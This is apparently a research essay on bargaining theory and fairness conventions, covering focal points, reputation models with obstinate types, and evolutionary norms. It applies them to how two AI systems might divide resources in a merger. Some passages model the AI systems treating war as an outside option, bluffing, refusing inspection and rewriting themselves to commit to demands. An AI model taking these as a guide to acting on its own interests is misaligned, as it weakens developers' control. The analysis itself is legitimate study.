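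The favoured player's payment also mattered. In two games, players could agree on an equal contract of 50 points each or on an unequal contract favouring either player. The less favoured player received 40 points in both games. Raising the favoured player's payment from 70 to 240 points reduced agreements on the equal contract from 71% to 36%, so more players accepted an unequal contract even though the difference in earnings was larger.

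Both players got nothing if they disagreed, so these results concern how much players with equal bargaining power will give up for equality. People rarely insisted on equality when another division would leave both better off. This matters for a merger because an equal split of resources can be wasteful, as when one system makes better use of metal and the other of energy.

Many pairs combined equality with the larger total by playing rock-paper-scissors to decide who would be favoured. They did this in about a quarter of the games in which either player could be favoured, and they almost always followed the result, although nothing bound them to it. When only one player could be favoured, they used it in about 2% of games. People seemed willing to use chance to choose between two mirror-image contracts, but not to settle every dispute. This somewhat supports the idea that two systems with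 indivisible goals would draw lots, though this would work only if the losing AI could not or would not back out.

Pairs were also more likely to choose the equal contract when it was a compromise between two unequal ones, one favouring each player. Averaged over all the games, 40% chose it in that case, compared with 35% when there was only one unequal contract. The difference was just significant (p = 0.05). It violates Nash's condition that removing an option nobody would have chosen should leave the result unchanged. If AI systems responded in the same way, one of them could make an even split more attractive by adding an extreme proposal that it never expected the other to accept.

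### When salience is not enough

Very small differences in what the players stand to gain can also make a focal point fail. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to choose the same option as a partner without communicating. When both players earned the same amount from a match, most chose the option that stood out. When each player earned slightly more from a different match, they often failed to coordinate. A player who thought about the extra money had to wonder whether the partner was thinking about it too, so the option that stood out was no longer the obvious choice.

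In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (2013), Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui had players claim valuable objects laid out on a "bargaining table". The objects' positions did not affect anyone's earnings, but they influenced who claimed which objects. These cues helped players coordinate even when following them gave one player more than the other. Each player could use the positions to decide which objects to claim. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, the labels singled out one option, but a small difference in pay gave one of the players a reason to prefer another.

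Experience can also create a focal point. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (1993), Binmore and three co-authors first had people bargain against programs that steered different groups towards different solutions. When members of a group then played one another, they began close to the outcome they had learned, and different groups ended up in different places. Afterwards, players tended to describe the outcome their own group had reached as fair. People can therefore acquire a convention from brief practice and judge fairness by it. However, the players' later claims drifted away from where the training had put them, to outcomes from which neither side could gain by changing its claim alone.

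These experiments suggest that training two AI systems on the same bargaining examples could give them a shared starting point. A small difference in what each stood to gain might still disrupt it if they had no other way to decide which of them should concede.

### What onlookers consider fair

The experiments so far treat equal division as fair and measure how far bargaining power moves people away from it. People who only observe a negotiation often judge fairness differently. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports studies in which third parties chose the morally best way to divide a fixed amount. In one study, the two sides were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation. In another, each could trade with somebody else. Both times, the judges overwhelmingly favoured the side with the advantage, and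 standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the amount was divided through a donation instead of a negotiation, the judges favoured equality or the disadvantaged side.

*Hard bargains and even splits*, a preprint, extends this work to people from diverse cultures, who also thought it fair to favour the stronger side in a bargain and the weaker side when nobody was bargaining.

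The judges had no money at stake, and people who think the stronger side should get more may not accept less themselves. Navarro and Veszteg's weaker players often refused an unequal deal that would have paid them. Still, the judges' views complicate the idea that human norms would lead AI systems to split things evenly. If people call an uneven deal fair whenever the parties are negotiating, text about negotiation would contain a convention of dividing according to power as well as the more familiar one of equal shares. Which convention applied could depend on whether a merger looked more like a negotiation or a shared gift.

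### Which explanations would apply to AI?

People may split equally because they dislike inequality, because they are cautious about what the other side will claim, or because one half stands out as an obvious share. More than one of these reasons can apply at once. An AI system without human feelings would have no automatic reason to dislike inequality.

A common model of that dislike, which Galeotti and colleagues use, gives player 1 a utility of

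x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two players' earnings. Player 1 loses α units of utility for each unit they earn less than player 2, and β for each unit they earn more. If α and β are both 0, player 1 cares only about their own earnings.

Even small values of α and β can change a bargain. In one of Galeotti's games, the players could take 50 points each or divide 110 points with 40 for one and 70 for the other. If the players care only about money, the Nash solution is the unequal contract, since 40 × 70 = 2,800 is more than 50 × 50 = 2,500. If α and β are both 0.1 for both players, the 30-point gap lowers their utilities to 37 and 67. The product falls to 2,479, so the Nash solution becomes the equal contract. A dislike of inequality too weak to matter in most situations could therefore explain why 71% of pairs chose the equal contract in the version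 where either player could be favoured.

The deals in which people gave up money they could have kept are harder to explain with the same model. In round 4 of the hen experiment, one player would have received 180 and the other 30 without a deal, while an equal deal paid 100 to each. The stronger player would prefer the equal deal only if 180 − 150β were less than 100, which requires β to be above 0.53. That player would have to count each unit of advantage over the other as more than half a unit of lost income. Some people may feel that strongly. Others may have found it awkward to demand more during a friendly chat, or may not have realised how much they were giving up.

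Another test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. But proposers often offer half. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher allowed the proposer only two possible offers. Responders refused an 80-20 division much more often when the proposer could have offered 50-50 than when the other possible offer was even more lopsided or favoured the responder. Dislike of the 80-20 outcome alone cannot explain this, because accepting or refusing it has the same consequences in every case. Responders were also reacting to what the offer implied about the proposer.

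Proposers' choices follow a similar pattern. In *The Relevance of Equal Splits in Ultimatum Games*, Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) let proposers demand either 85% or a share near one half. Proposers demanded 85% much less often when the other choice was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%, which is hard to explain without treating one half as special.

People may also split equally because they care what others think of them. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) reported that people kept more closely to equal splits when others could blame them for an unequal one than when it might have been due to luck. An AI system would have this reason to share equally only if its training had given it something like a concern for approval, or if a bad reputation would lose it future deals. The face-to-face sacrifices that Hoffman and Spitzer found seem especially unlikely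 to carry over to AI systems.

Anbarci and Feltovich give a good reason to think that feelings are only part of the explanation. They could see no reason why people would dislike inequality more when making simultaneous claims than when exchanging offers. Yet when an equal split was acceptable to both players, the response to power was 0.25 with simultaneous claims and 0.68 with exchanged offers. The main difference between the two procedures is how much each player has to guess. An inequality-averse player might also claim less because of what they expect from others, so the comparison does not rule feelings out. It does show that the same kind of people can look much more or less fair depending on how they bargain.

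Caution alone can produce that result, even without a taste for fairness. Suppose two players claim shares of 100 units, with disagreement payoffs of 40 and 20. Split-the-difference would give them 60 and 40. If the stronger player thinks the other will claim either 50 or 40, a claim of 50 is certain to succeed. Claiming 60 yields 60 if the other claims 40, but only the disagreement payoff of 40 if the other claims 50. If the chance that the other claims 50 is above one half, the stronger player does better on average by claiming 50 too. The same reasoning would apply to any two systems that had to commit to demands without seeing each other's, as in DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining.

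By the same calculation, caution would stop protecting an equal split if the stronger player's disagreement payoff were 55 instead of 40, because a successful claim of 50 would then be worse for that player than no deal. Exchanging offers would also weaken the protection, because bargaining could continue after a rejected first offer of 60-40. Both changes led Anbarci and Feltovich's players to use more of their bargaining power. AI systems that could negotiate at length or inspect each other's plans would have to guess even less.

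A cautious player also needs a division that both sides might expect. The stronger player in the example claims 50 only because the weaker player might do the same, and the stronger player expects this because an equal split is salient. Two systems that had learned a 60-40 convention could reach 60-40 by the same reasoning. The human experiments therefore give AI systems a reason to follow a shared convention when demands are risky and both sides gain from it, but little reason to accept less than they could get without a deal.

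## Why would an agent with no taste for fairness respect a salient division?

Two systems that care only about their own shares may both settle for half because each expects the other to insist on it. The simplest model of this is the Nash demand game, in which each player makes one claim without seeing the other's, as in Schelling's experiment with $100. If the claims add up to more than the total, both get their disagreement payoffs.

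Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, both get nothing if their claims total more than 100, and A expects B to claim 50. A would get nothing by claiming more than 50 and fewer units by claiming less, so A claims 50. B reasons the same way about A. These claims form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own claim. Claims of 70 and 30, or of 99 and 1, are also equilibria. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) points out that 50.55-49.45 is as much an equilibrium as 50-50.

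Other equilibria waste part of the total. For example, each player might claim 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. Against such an opponent, a claim of 30 always succeeds and a claim of 70 succeeds with probability 3/7, so either claim yields 30 on average. In about a third of games, both players claim 70 and get nothing. Each player averages 30, compared with the 50 it would get from an even split.

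Better disagreement payoffs shrink the set of equilibria but leave more than one, so rationality doesn't determine which division the agents choose. With the earlier war payoffs of 48 and 32, every efficient division that gives A between 48 and 68 is still an equilibrium.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains how culture can shape behaviour even if everyone is selfish. He imagines two islands where people meet in pairs and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each, and two aggressive people get 20 each. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. People expect friendliness on one island and aggression on the other, and on both islands each person does best by behaving as the others are expected to. Anyone who was friendly on the aggressive island would get 0 instead of 20, so that island stays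 poor even though its people want the same things as those on the other island.

A dividing rule can persist in the same way, even if neither system thinks it is just. If everyone expects the stronger system to claim 60 and the weaker one 40, a weaker system that claims 50 causes a clash and gets 32 instead of 40. If everyone expects equal claims, a stronger system that claims 60 also causes a clash and gets 48 instead of 50.

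### Schelling's case against symmetry

Nash and the economist John Harsanyi thought that rational players could work out the division from the payoffs, without using labels or history. Harsanyi argued that a rational bargainer won't expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would in the same position. If the two positions are identical, this leads to an equal split.

Schelling attacked that step in an appendix on abandoning symmetry in game theory. He imagined two players who can share $100 as soon as they agree how, and who readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. Both value money in proportion to its amount, and both know this. Schelling asked where B went wrong. B correctly expected A to demand $80, and A correctly expected B to accept $20, perhaps because both had read that two earlier players split the money this way. Their expectations were consistent, even if an observer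 finds them strange. To call B irrational, the observer would have to make symmetry part of the definition of rationality.

Harsanyi's defenders could reply that the players would never both arrive at 80-20. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents that give each player something, and two players choosing at random would almost never pick the same one. Schelling agreed that the players need a clue. Symmetry is a good one because only one division is symmetrical, and in a game without names or history it may be the only clue available. But his experiments had shown that people can also use other clues, such as the incomes in his tax problem. How often symmetry wins therefore depends on the players and their circumstances, and mathematics alone can't determine it.

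Schelling applied the same reasoning to the theorists. Nash's solution and a rival one by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite both rest on mathematical principles, yet they recommend different divisions. He took this as a sign that even mathematicians may not share enough of a mathematical aesthetic to coordinate. A formula may attract game theorists because it stands out to them, much as Grand Central Station stood out to people from New Haven.

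Such clues can matter even when players can talk. Schelling illustrated this with a game in which the players can talk and revise their offers until midnight. Recording an offer takes some time, so there is a last moment to start recording one. At that moment each player must choose a final offer without knowing the other's, so the talks end in a silent demand game. Either player can bring this about by refusing to agree earlier, so neither will accept less in the talks than it expects to get from the silent game.

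Earlier talk can still affect that ending. Suppose the players must divide 100 different objects and name exactly who gets which. If A has listed the 80 it wants and B has refused, A's list may still be the only complete proposal that both can match at midnight. Two systems designing a successor would face a similar problem, since they would have to agree on an exact specification as well as a percentage. The system that wrote the first complete draft could gain an advantage.

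### Can payoffs alone choose the division?

Harsanyi spent decades trying to meet Schelling's challenge. In 1988, he and the economist Reinhard Selten published a general theory for selecting one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling had already objected, in Myerson's account, that any theorist can regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing if everyone accepts it. An 80-20 split would also be self-enforcing if everyone accepted it. Myerson adds that telling players which equilibrium to choose is close to political leadership, and that the players may see it that way.

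Nash had a better argument, which doesn't require the players to accept a rule beforehand. In 1953, he considered players who are slightly unsure which pairs of claims will fit. Let h be the probability that two claims fit. It falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as their total passes 100. A chooses its claim x to maximise its expected gain over war, (x − 48) × h. Raising x slightly increases the gain but also the risk of losing it, and the two effects balance when

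x − 48 = h / (the rate at which h falls)

B's claim y must satisfy the same equation with y − 32 on the left. The right-hand side depends only on the total, so both players' gains must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the claims approach 58 and 42, which is split-the-difference. If they started from 50-50, A would lose only 2 units in a clash and B would lose 18, so A could risk raising its claim slightly and B would have reason to lower its own.

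Rasmusen builds a model on the same idea. Each player chooses how tough to be and gets a share equal to its fraction of their combined toughness. The probability that talks collapse is their combined toughness divided by 12. In the only equilibrium both choose 3, so they split equally if they agree, but half of all talks collapse. Rasmusen then shows that changing how the risk grows with toughness can make collapse arbitrarily rare while the split stays equal. It stays equal because the player with the larger share always has more to lose from a collapse, and so has less reason to be tough.

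These arguments show that payoffs can favour one division even when many are equilibria. But Nash's calculation assumes that both players face the same uncertainty about what will fit. If they don't, the right-hand sides of their equations differ, and their gains may differ too. Schelling also thought the step from the uncertain game to the exact one was suggestive but not logically necessary. Players who know exactly what will fit, and who have always split equally, have no reason to change.

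The evidence from people is mixed. Roth and Malouf's lottery-ticket experiment counts against Harsanyi's view as a description of people, but the groups that Binmore and three co-authors trained drifted away over time from the outcomes they had learned. A convention may therefore need something to deter players from trying slightly tougher claims, such as the chance that the other player might really refuse anything less than the conventional share.

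### Pretending to be obstinate

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies bargaining in which each player has a small chance of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. The obstinate player may be following a "rule of thumb" or a "bargaining convention". A rational player can demand the same share and hope to pass for the obstinate type, because the opponent can't tell them apart.

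If both do this and their demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to give in. Neither can safely propose a compromise. If A offers one, it reveals that it is rational. B could still be obstinate, so A would rather give in now than later, and B gains by continuing to act obstinate. When offers follow each other quickly, revealing oneself as rational therefore amounts to accepting the other side's demand. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds for almost any order of offers, so the order and timing of offers hardly matter after the opening demands. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, each player's share depends on how quickly each can respond.

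A selfish system has a reason to respect a convention if a few other systems insist on it. Suppose that 1% of systems insist on half, and that no system insists on any other share. A rational system that demanded 60% would reveal at once that it was not one of the stubborn ones. The other system would then hold out for half, and the first would soon give in. So both ask for half from the start, although 99% of systems would have taken less. The same reasoning would preserve a 60-40 division if the stubborn minority insisted on that.

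### How quickly each side gives in

When obstinate types make incompatible demands, each player waits for the other to concede. Let a<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>B</sub> be the shares that A and B demand, which add up to more than 1, and let r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> be their discount rates. At a rate of 0.1 a day, a share loses about 10% of its value for each day of delay.

If B gives in now, it gets 1 − a<sub>A</sub>. Waiting for a short time dt costs it r<sub>B</sub>(1 − a<sub>A</sub>)dt. But A might give in during that time. If A gives in at rate λ<sub>A</sub>, the probability is λ<sub>A</sub>dt, and B would then get a<sub>B</sub> instead of 1 − a<sub>A</sub>, a gain of a<sub>A</sub> + a<sub>B</sub> − 1. If A gave in faster than the rate that balances this cost and gain, B would always wait. If A gave in more slowly, B would give up at once. In equilibrium the two are equal:

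λ<sub>A</sub>(a<sub>A</sub> + a<sub>B</sub> − 1) = r<sub>B</sub>(1 − a<sub>A</sub>)

The same argument applies with the players exchanged, so player i facing player j gives in at the rate

λ<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>j</sub>(1 − a<sub>i</sub>) / (a<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>j</sub> − 1)

Only rational players ever give in, so the longer A holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. Eventually only an obstinate A would still be holding out. The same must become true of B at the same moment. If it became true of A first, a rational B would give in immediately, so a rational A would have done better to wait than to give in shortly before.

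Suppose A demands 0.6, B demands 0.5, both discount at 0.1, and each is obstinate with probability 0.01. A's rate is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.4, and B's is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.5. At these rates, B would take 9.2 days to reach the point at which only an obstinate type remains, and A would take 11.5. A has to make up the difference at the start by giving in immediately with some probability F. For both to finish after 9.2 days,

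(1 − F) × e<sup>−0.4 × 9.21</sup> = 0.01

so F is about 0.60. The formula that Abreu and Gul give for the opening concession produces the same figure, 0.602, as does the version in a set of lecture notes, Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*.

A rational B gets 0.5 if A gives in at once, and otherwise expects only the 0.4 it could get by giving in itself, so its average is 0.46. A rational A expects 0.50, the amount it could get by giving in immediately. The two shares add up to 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 is lost to delay. A therefore still expects more than B, even though A usually gives in.

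### Modest demands and patient players

B would do worse by copying A's demand. If both asked for 0.6, neither would have to give in at the start, and delay would leave each with an expected 0.40. The table shows what the same formulas give for four possible demands by B, with A's demand kept at 0.6 and each side's chance of being obstinate at 1%.

| B's demand | A's rate | B's rate | Chance that A gives in at once | A expects | B expects |
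|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 72% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One half has no special place here, since B does equally well by demanding 0.55 and slightly better by demanding about 0.53. A smaller demand helps B because it gives A more to lose by waiting. B must then give in faster to keep A willing to wait, so B looks obstinate sooner if it holds out. The same effect occurs when both demands are greedy. If A demands 0.8 and B demands 0.7, A gives in at once with probability 0.78, and B expects 0.59 to A's 0.30. B benefits from demanding less than A, even though 70% is not a fair share.

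The more modest demand doesn't always win. If the demands are again 0.6 and 0.5 but A is twice as patient, with a discount rate of 0.05, B's concession rate falls to 0.25 and B gives in at once with probability 0.82. That probability is the same if A is only as patient as B but has a 10% chance of being obstinate instead of 1%. A developer known for building inflexible systems could therefore gain from that reputation even when a particular system was bluffing.

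If obstinate types exist for a wide range of demands and are all very rare, patience decides the outcome. A can be almost sure of getting r<sub>B</sub> / (r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>) by demanding it. Any incompatible demand by B exceeds r<sub>A</sub> / (r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>), so the formula gives B a lower rate than A. B then has to give in at the start with a probability that approaches 1 as obstinacy becomes rarer. B can secure the remaining share in the same way. Equally patient players therefore divide equally, while a player that discounts half as fast as the other gets two-thirds. Levin observes that this matches the Nash bargaining solution, although the formula in his notes has the two discount rates reversed.

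If obstinate players insist on only a few different shares, the result depends on which shares those are. Suppose the players are exactly alike and the mildest obstinate demand on either side is 0.6 of the total. Each player then expects about 0.4, and delay destroys the remaining fifth, however rare obstinacy is. Abreu and Gul show that for almost any difference in patience, this loss disappears as obstinacy becomes vanishingly rare. Two AI systems with similar designs might be unusually close to exactly alike, and a shared habit of insisting on half would then prevent the loss.

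The patience result also depends on where obstinate demands come from. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally stubborn*, stubborn players choose which share to insist on. When they are rare, any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium, so something like a focal point would again have to select the division. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies players who can also help or harm each other while they bargain. Standard theory allows almost any division in this setting, but adding a rich set of player types selects one. According to Levin, it is the Nash solution with the threats that the players would choose for themselves. If a conflict continued during negotiations, reputation would therefore make the division depend on power again.

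### When leaving beats giving in

A bluff works only if the other side would rather give in than leave. Compte and Jehiel (2002) prove in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that good enough outside options can remove the incentive to bluff. If each player would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, then in the only equilibrium both reveal themselves as rational as soon as they can. A similar result holds when only one player has an outside option, or when the options may appear only later.

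Suppose A's obstinate type demands 0.6, which leaves B 0.4, and B could get 0.45 elsewhere. B would therefore leave rather than accept. If a rational A imitated the obstinate type, it would get only its own outside option, so it has no reason to try.

For merging systems, the outside option might be war. If A can expect 48 units from war and B 32, B would rather fight than accept a demand by A above 68, and A would rather fight than accept a demand by B above 52, so bluffing beyond those limits is pointless. If the only obstinate types demanded 70 for A and 60 for B, two rational systems with equal patience would stop bluffing and split about equally. But A could still gain by pretending to insist on 60, and B by pretending to insist on 50.

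These limits differ when the systems are unequally strong. If A's chance of winning is 0.7, the war payoffs are 56 for A and 24 for B, so A can bluff up to 76 but B only up to 44. B can no longer gain by posing as a system that insists on half, because A would rather fight, and if B truly insisted on half, there would be a war. The stubborn minority therefore can't hold selfish systems to an equal split when one side can get more than half by force. A more destructive war would restore the minority's effect. If fighting destroyed 90 of the 100 units, both systems would accept almost any demand rather than fight, so B could again pose as an obstinate equal splitter, and either could pose as something much greedier.

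In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (2022), Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen tested this in a laboratory. Participants took turns making offers over an amount that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions, they knew they might face a robot that always demanded 70%. Some participants had an outside option of one-third, which was more than the 30% the robots' demand left them. When robots were present, this option sharply reduced both imitation of the robots and delay, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. Without robots, it reduced delay but not imitation. Apparently, the option could change what participants imitated only if they shared an idea of what an obstinate player would demand.

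The outside option did not make participants better off overall, because they used it too often. Some gave up money by leaving instead of accepting an unequal offer. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this largely to a concern for fairness, which systems that cared only about resources would lack. Such systems might follow the theory's predictions more closely than people did, provided they shared the same expectations about which obstinate types they could face.

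These models also assume that each player knows the value of the other's outside option. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) drops that assumption for a seller who is unsure which of many possible valuations and outside options the buyer has. If commitment is very rare, the seller asks for less than the buyer's lowest possible outside option or half the buyer's lowest possible valuation, whichever is larger. With a lowest valuation of 60 and a lowest outside option of 10, the price is below 30 even for a buyer who values the good at 100. By analogy, a system that badly wanted a merger might get good terms as long as the other side thought the system might have little interest in merging.

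### Would reading each other's code end the bluffing?

Rational players can imitate obstinate ones only because nobody can tell them apart. If A and B could inspect each other's code and prove that neither contained a fixed demand, neither could bluff. A nearly conclusive inspection would remove most of the delay, but A would still be the one to back down. Suppose A demands 0.6 and B demands 0.5, and the inspection cuts each side's chance of being obstinate from one in a hundred to one in a million. A would then give in at once with probability 0.94 instead of 0.60.

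Being easier to read can also be a disadvantage. Suppose A inspects B and lowers its estimate of the chance that B is obstinate to one in a million, while B learns nothing about A and still puts A's chance at one in a hundred. B is then almost certain to give in immediately, and its demand for half fails against A's demand for 60%. An AI whose developer had published its workings could lose this way to one whose developer had kept them secret, so the first AI would have reason to refuse inspection unless both systems became readable at the same time.

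Inspection also gives systems a reason to become obstinate rather than pretend to be. Schelling imagined adding a turnstile to his bargaining game, through which a player can leave but not return. The first player to record a favourable offer and walk out wins, because the other can then only accept it or get nothing. An AI that could rewrite itself to accept no less than 60%, and show the other side that it had done so, would have the same advantage. If both did this at once, they would reach no deal. They might instead install conditional programs like those in DiGiovanni's model, including explicit rules for refusing unfair offers. Obstinate systems might also die out if they lost too many deals, leaving none for others to imitate.

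The attempt to become obstinate might fail, perhaps because a developer could still change the system back. Abreu and Gul discuss a model of this kind by the economist Shinsuke Kambe, in which players choose any demand and then have a small chance of becoming unable to accept less. When that chance is tiny and similar for both players, the more patient one again gets the larger share.

Two systems, A and B, that could read each other completely but could not commit themselves would still have to agree on a division. Talks with a deadline would end in Schelling's midnight game. A could look in B's code for the claim B was about to make, but might find only an instruction to claim whatever B expected A to leave.

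## Do fairness conventions last, or do they come to mirror power?

Two systems that each base their choice on what they expect the other to choose need a precedent to follow. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young worked out how precedents become a convention that nobody planned, and which conventions last longest.

### How mistakes move a convention

Young imagined two populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, a member of one plays the Nash demand game with a member of the other. Each player looks at what the other side claimed in a random sample of recent bargains, then makes the claim that would earn the most on average against that sample. Now and then a player makes some other claim, by mistake or as an experiment. The new claims join the record and the oldest drop out.

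If every bargain on record is 50-50, everyone claims 50 and the convention continues. A 60-40 convention sustains itself in the same way, and only a cluster of mistakes can dislodge either one.

Suppose the two populations have the war payoffs from the earlier example, 48 for each A and 32 for each B. A 50-50 deal then gives A 2 units more than war and B 18 more. Everyone samples 100 past bargains, claims are in whole units, and mistaken claims stay within the range that both sides prefer to war. If some As in B's sample claimed 51, B can keep claiming 50 and lose 18 units whenever it meets such a claim, or claim 49 and lose 1 unit every time. Conceding is better for B once more than one-eighteenth of the sample claimed 51, which takes 6 mistakes. A loses only 2 units in a clash, so 51 Bs in its sample would have to make the same mistake before A did better by conceding.

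| Convention | A's gain over war | B's gain over war | Mistakes before B concedes a unit | Mistakes before A concedes a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 51 |
| 54-46 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| 58-42 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 62-38 | 14 | 6 | 17 | 8 |

The 58-42 convention is the hardest to leave. When mistakes are rare, 11 in one sample are far less likely than 6, so in the very long run the populations spend nearly all their time close to 58-42. This is the split-the-difference division, although nobody in the model has calculated it or knows of it. Young proved more generally that if both sides are equally well informed, the lasting convention approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

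Unequal information shifts the lasting convention. Suppose both sides get nothing without a deal, but members of group A sample 60 past bargains and members of group B only 40. A given number of mistakes is a smaller fraction of A's sample, so A is slower to concede, and the lasting convention is 60-40 in A's favor. In *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, O'Connor (2022) describes this as an advantage for the group with more memories, because that group changes its claims less often.

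The lasting convention is therefore an equal split when the two populations have the same utility functions, disagreement payoffs and information. It is also an equal split when bargainers sometimes switch roles, as long as neither role gives an advantage of its own.

The long-run norm depends largely on what kind of mistakes people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* combines theory with a laboratory experiment and compares four candidates for that norm. The most likely was the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains over having no deal. The participants could not see what their potential partners would earn, so they could not have been acting out of concern for others or following an existing rule for sharing. In the example, equal gains again means a 58-42 split.

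### How equal demands spread

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a single population in which people copy whatever demands have done well. In the version O'Connor sets out, scaled here to 100 units, people can demand 30, 50 or 70. The population usually ends up with everyone demanding 50, because that is the only demand that adds up to exactly 100 when two people make it.

It can also get stuck in the wasteful mixture of 30s and 70s described earlier, in which each person averages 30. A lone newcomer who demanded half would succeed only against people who demand 30, and would average about 21. But if more than 30% of the population demanded half, and the rest kept the same proportions of 30s and 70s, demanding half would give the highest average.

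Equal demands can spread from a much smaller starting share of the population if people often meet others who follow the same rule. Two people who demand half each get it, while two who demand 70% get nothing. Once more than about 17% of each person's meetings are with people who follow the same rule, demanding half can spread through the mixed population even if only a few people do it at first. Copies of one AI system that dealt mostly with each other might easily meet this condition. That would explain equal sharing among the copies, but not between them and anyone else.

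### Unequal norms between visible groups

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, ran simulations with the same three demands. Each agent remembered a fixed number of past opponents and made the demand that did best against them, but occasionally made a random one. One run with 100 identical agents came close to equal sharing after 80 periods. Another run, from a different starting point, reached the mixture of 30s and 70s and stayed there for over a billion periods.

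Axtell and colleagues then marked half the agents as dark and half as light. The marks had nothing to do with strength or skill, but agents could remember how each colour had behaved. After 225 periods of one run, agents shared equally with their own colour, but when the colours met, dark agents claimed 70 and light agents claimed 30. Accidents in the early encounters had set this pattern, and afterwards each light agent did best by claiming 30 from dark ones. In another run, the dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light ones, who also kept clashing with each other.

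The payoffs explain why the equal norm still wins in the very long run. An agent used to equal splits lowers its claim to 30 only if more than 40% of the opponents it remembers claimed 70. A dark agent used to taking 70 lowers its claim to 50 once more than about 29% of the light opponents it remembers claimed 50. So it takes fewer mistakes to undo the unequal norm than the equal one. But this can take a very long time. Even with ten agents of each colour and memories of ten encounters, Axtell and colleagues found the change too rare to study systematically.

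An unequal norm of this kind also needs group marks that agents can't change. O'Connor reports models by Popa and colleagues in which agents can adopt another group's mark. Disadvantaged agents then switch groups, and the inequality collapses. Powerful groups therefore have a reason to make their marks hard to copy. A strong AI developer might similarly want its systems to carry proof of who built them.

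A minority can lose out even when it is as strong as the majority. Its members meet majority members more often than majority members meet them, so they learn faster how to deal with the other group. In many of the models O'Connor surveys, the minority quickly learns to make safe, low demands, which the majority then learns to exploit. When high demands yield more on average, learning faster can favour the minority.

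### Does sophistication wear fairness away?

Young's agents react to past play without thinking ahead. A cleverer agent could predict how its opponent will react to past play and choose the best reply. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, found that such agents sometimes do better. But if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome, and between equals that means an equal split.

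Adaptability can be a weakness in bargaining. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) compared obstinate agents with sophisticated ones, who recognise an opponent's strategy and adapt to it. When both sides know how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

In a population of flexible agents, everyone splits equally with each other but takes whatever an inflexible opponent leaves. A newcomer who always demands 99 of 100 units would get 99 from each of them, but nothing from fair agents, who insist on half. Flexible agents would do only 1 unit better than fair agents against the newcomer.

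Uncertainty about the total weakens this result. If the total is sometimes 80, two agents who each insist on 50 units get nothing in those cases, whereas a flexible agent can adjust its demand. Ellingsen found that sophisticated behaviour appears when the environment is noisy enough. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ellingsen (1995) adds that flexible agents attract greedy ones, so bargaining then sometimes ends in conflict.

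Learning may also fail to remove the habit of refusing unfair offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied learning in the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. If a responder refuses an offer of 10 units out of 100, the responder loses 10 and the proposer loses 90, so proposers have much more reason to learn to avoid refusals than responders have to stop refusing. Gale and colleagues argue that this makes responders' behaviour noisier, and that learning readily leads to outcomes in which responders keep refusing low offers.

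Obstinate bargainers may survive even if rational ones can imitate them whenever doing so would earn more. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, subtracted a small amount from rational players' payoffs for their more sophisticated behaviour. If the deduction is 0.1 units a bargain, rational players who split 100 equally end up with 49.9 each, while someone who always demands half gets 50 from them. As Heggedal and colleagues summarise the result, evolution does not eliminate obstinate types, however small the deduction, provided that the initial population contains pairs whose demands are compatible.

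Abreu and Sethi's result explains why stubbornness survives, but it doesn't show that stubborn people will demand fair shares. Two people who each insist on half are compatible, and so are one who insists on 60 percent and one who insists on 40 percent.

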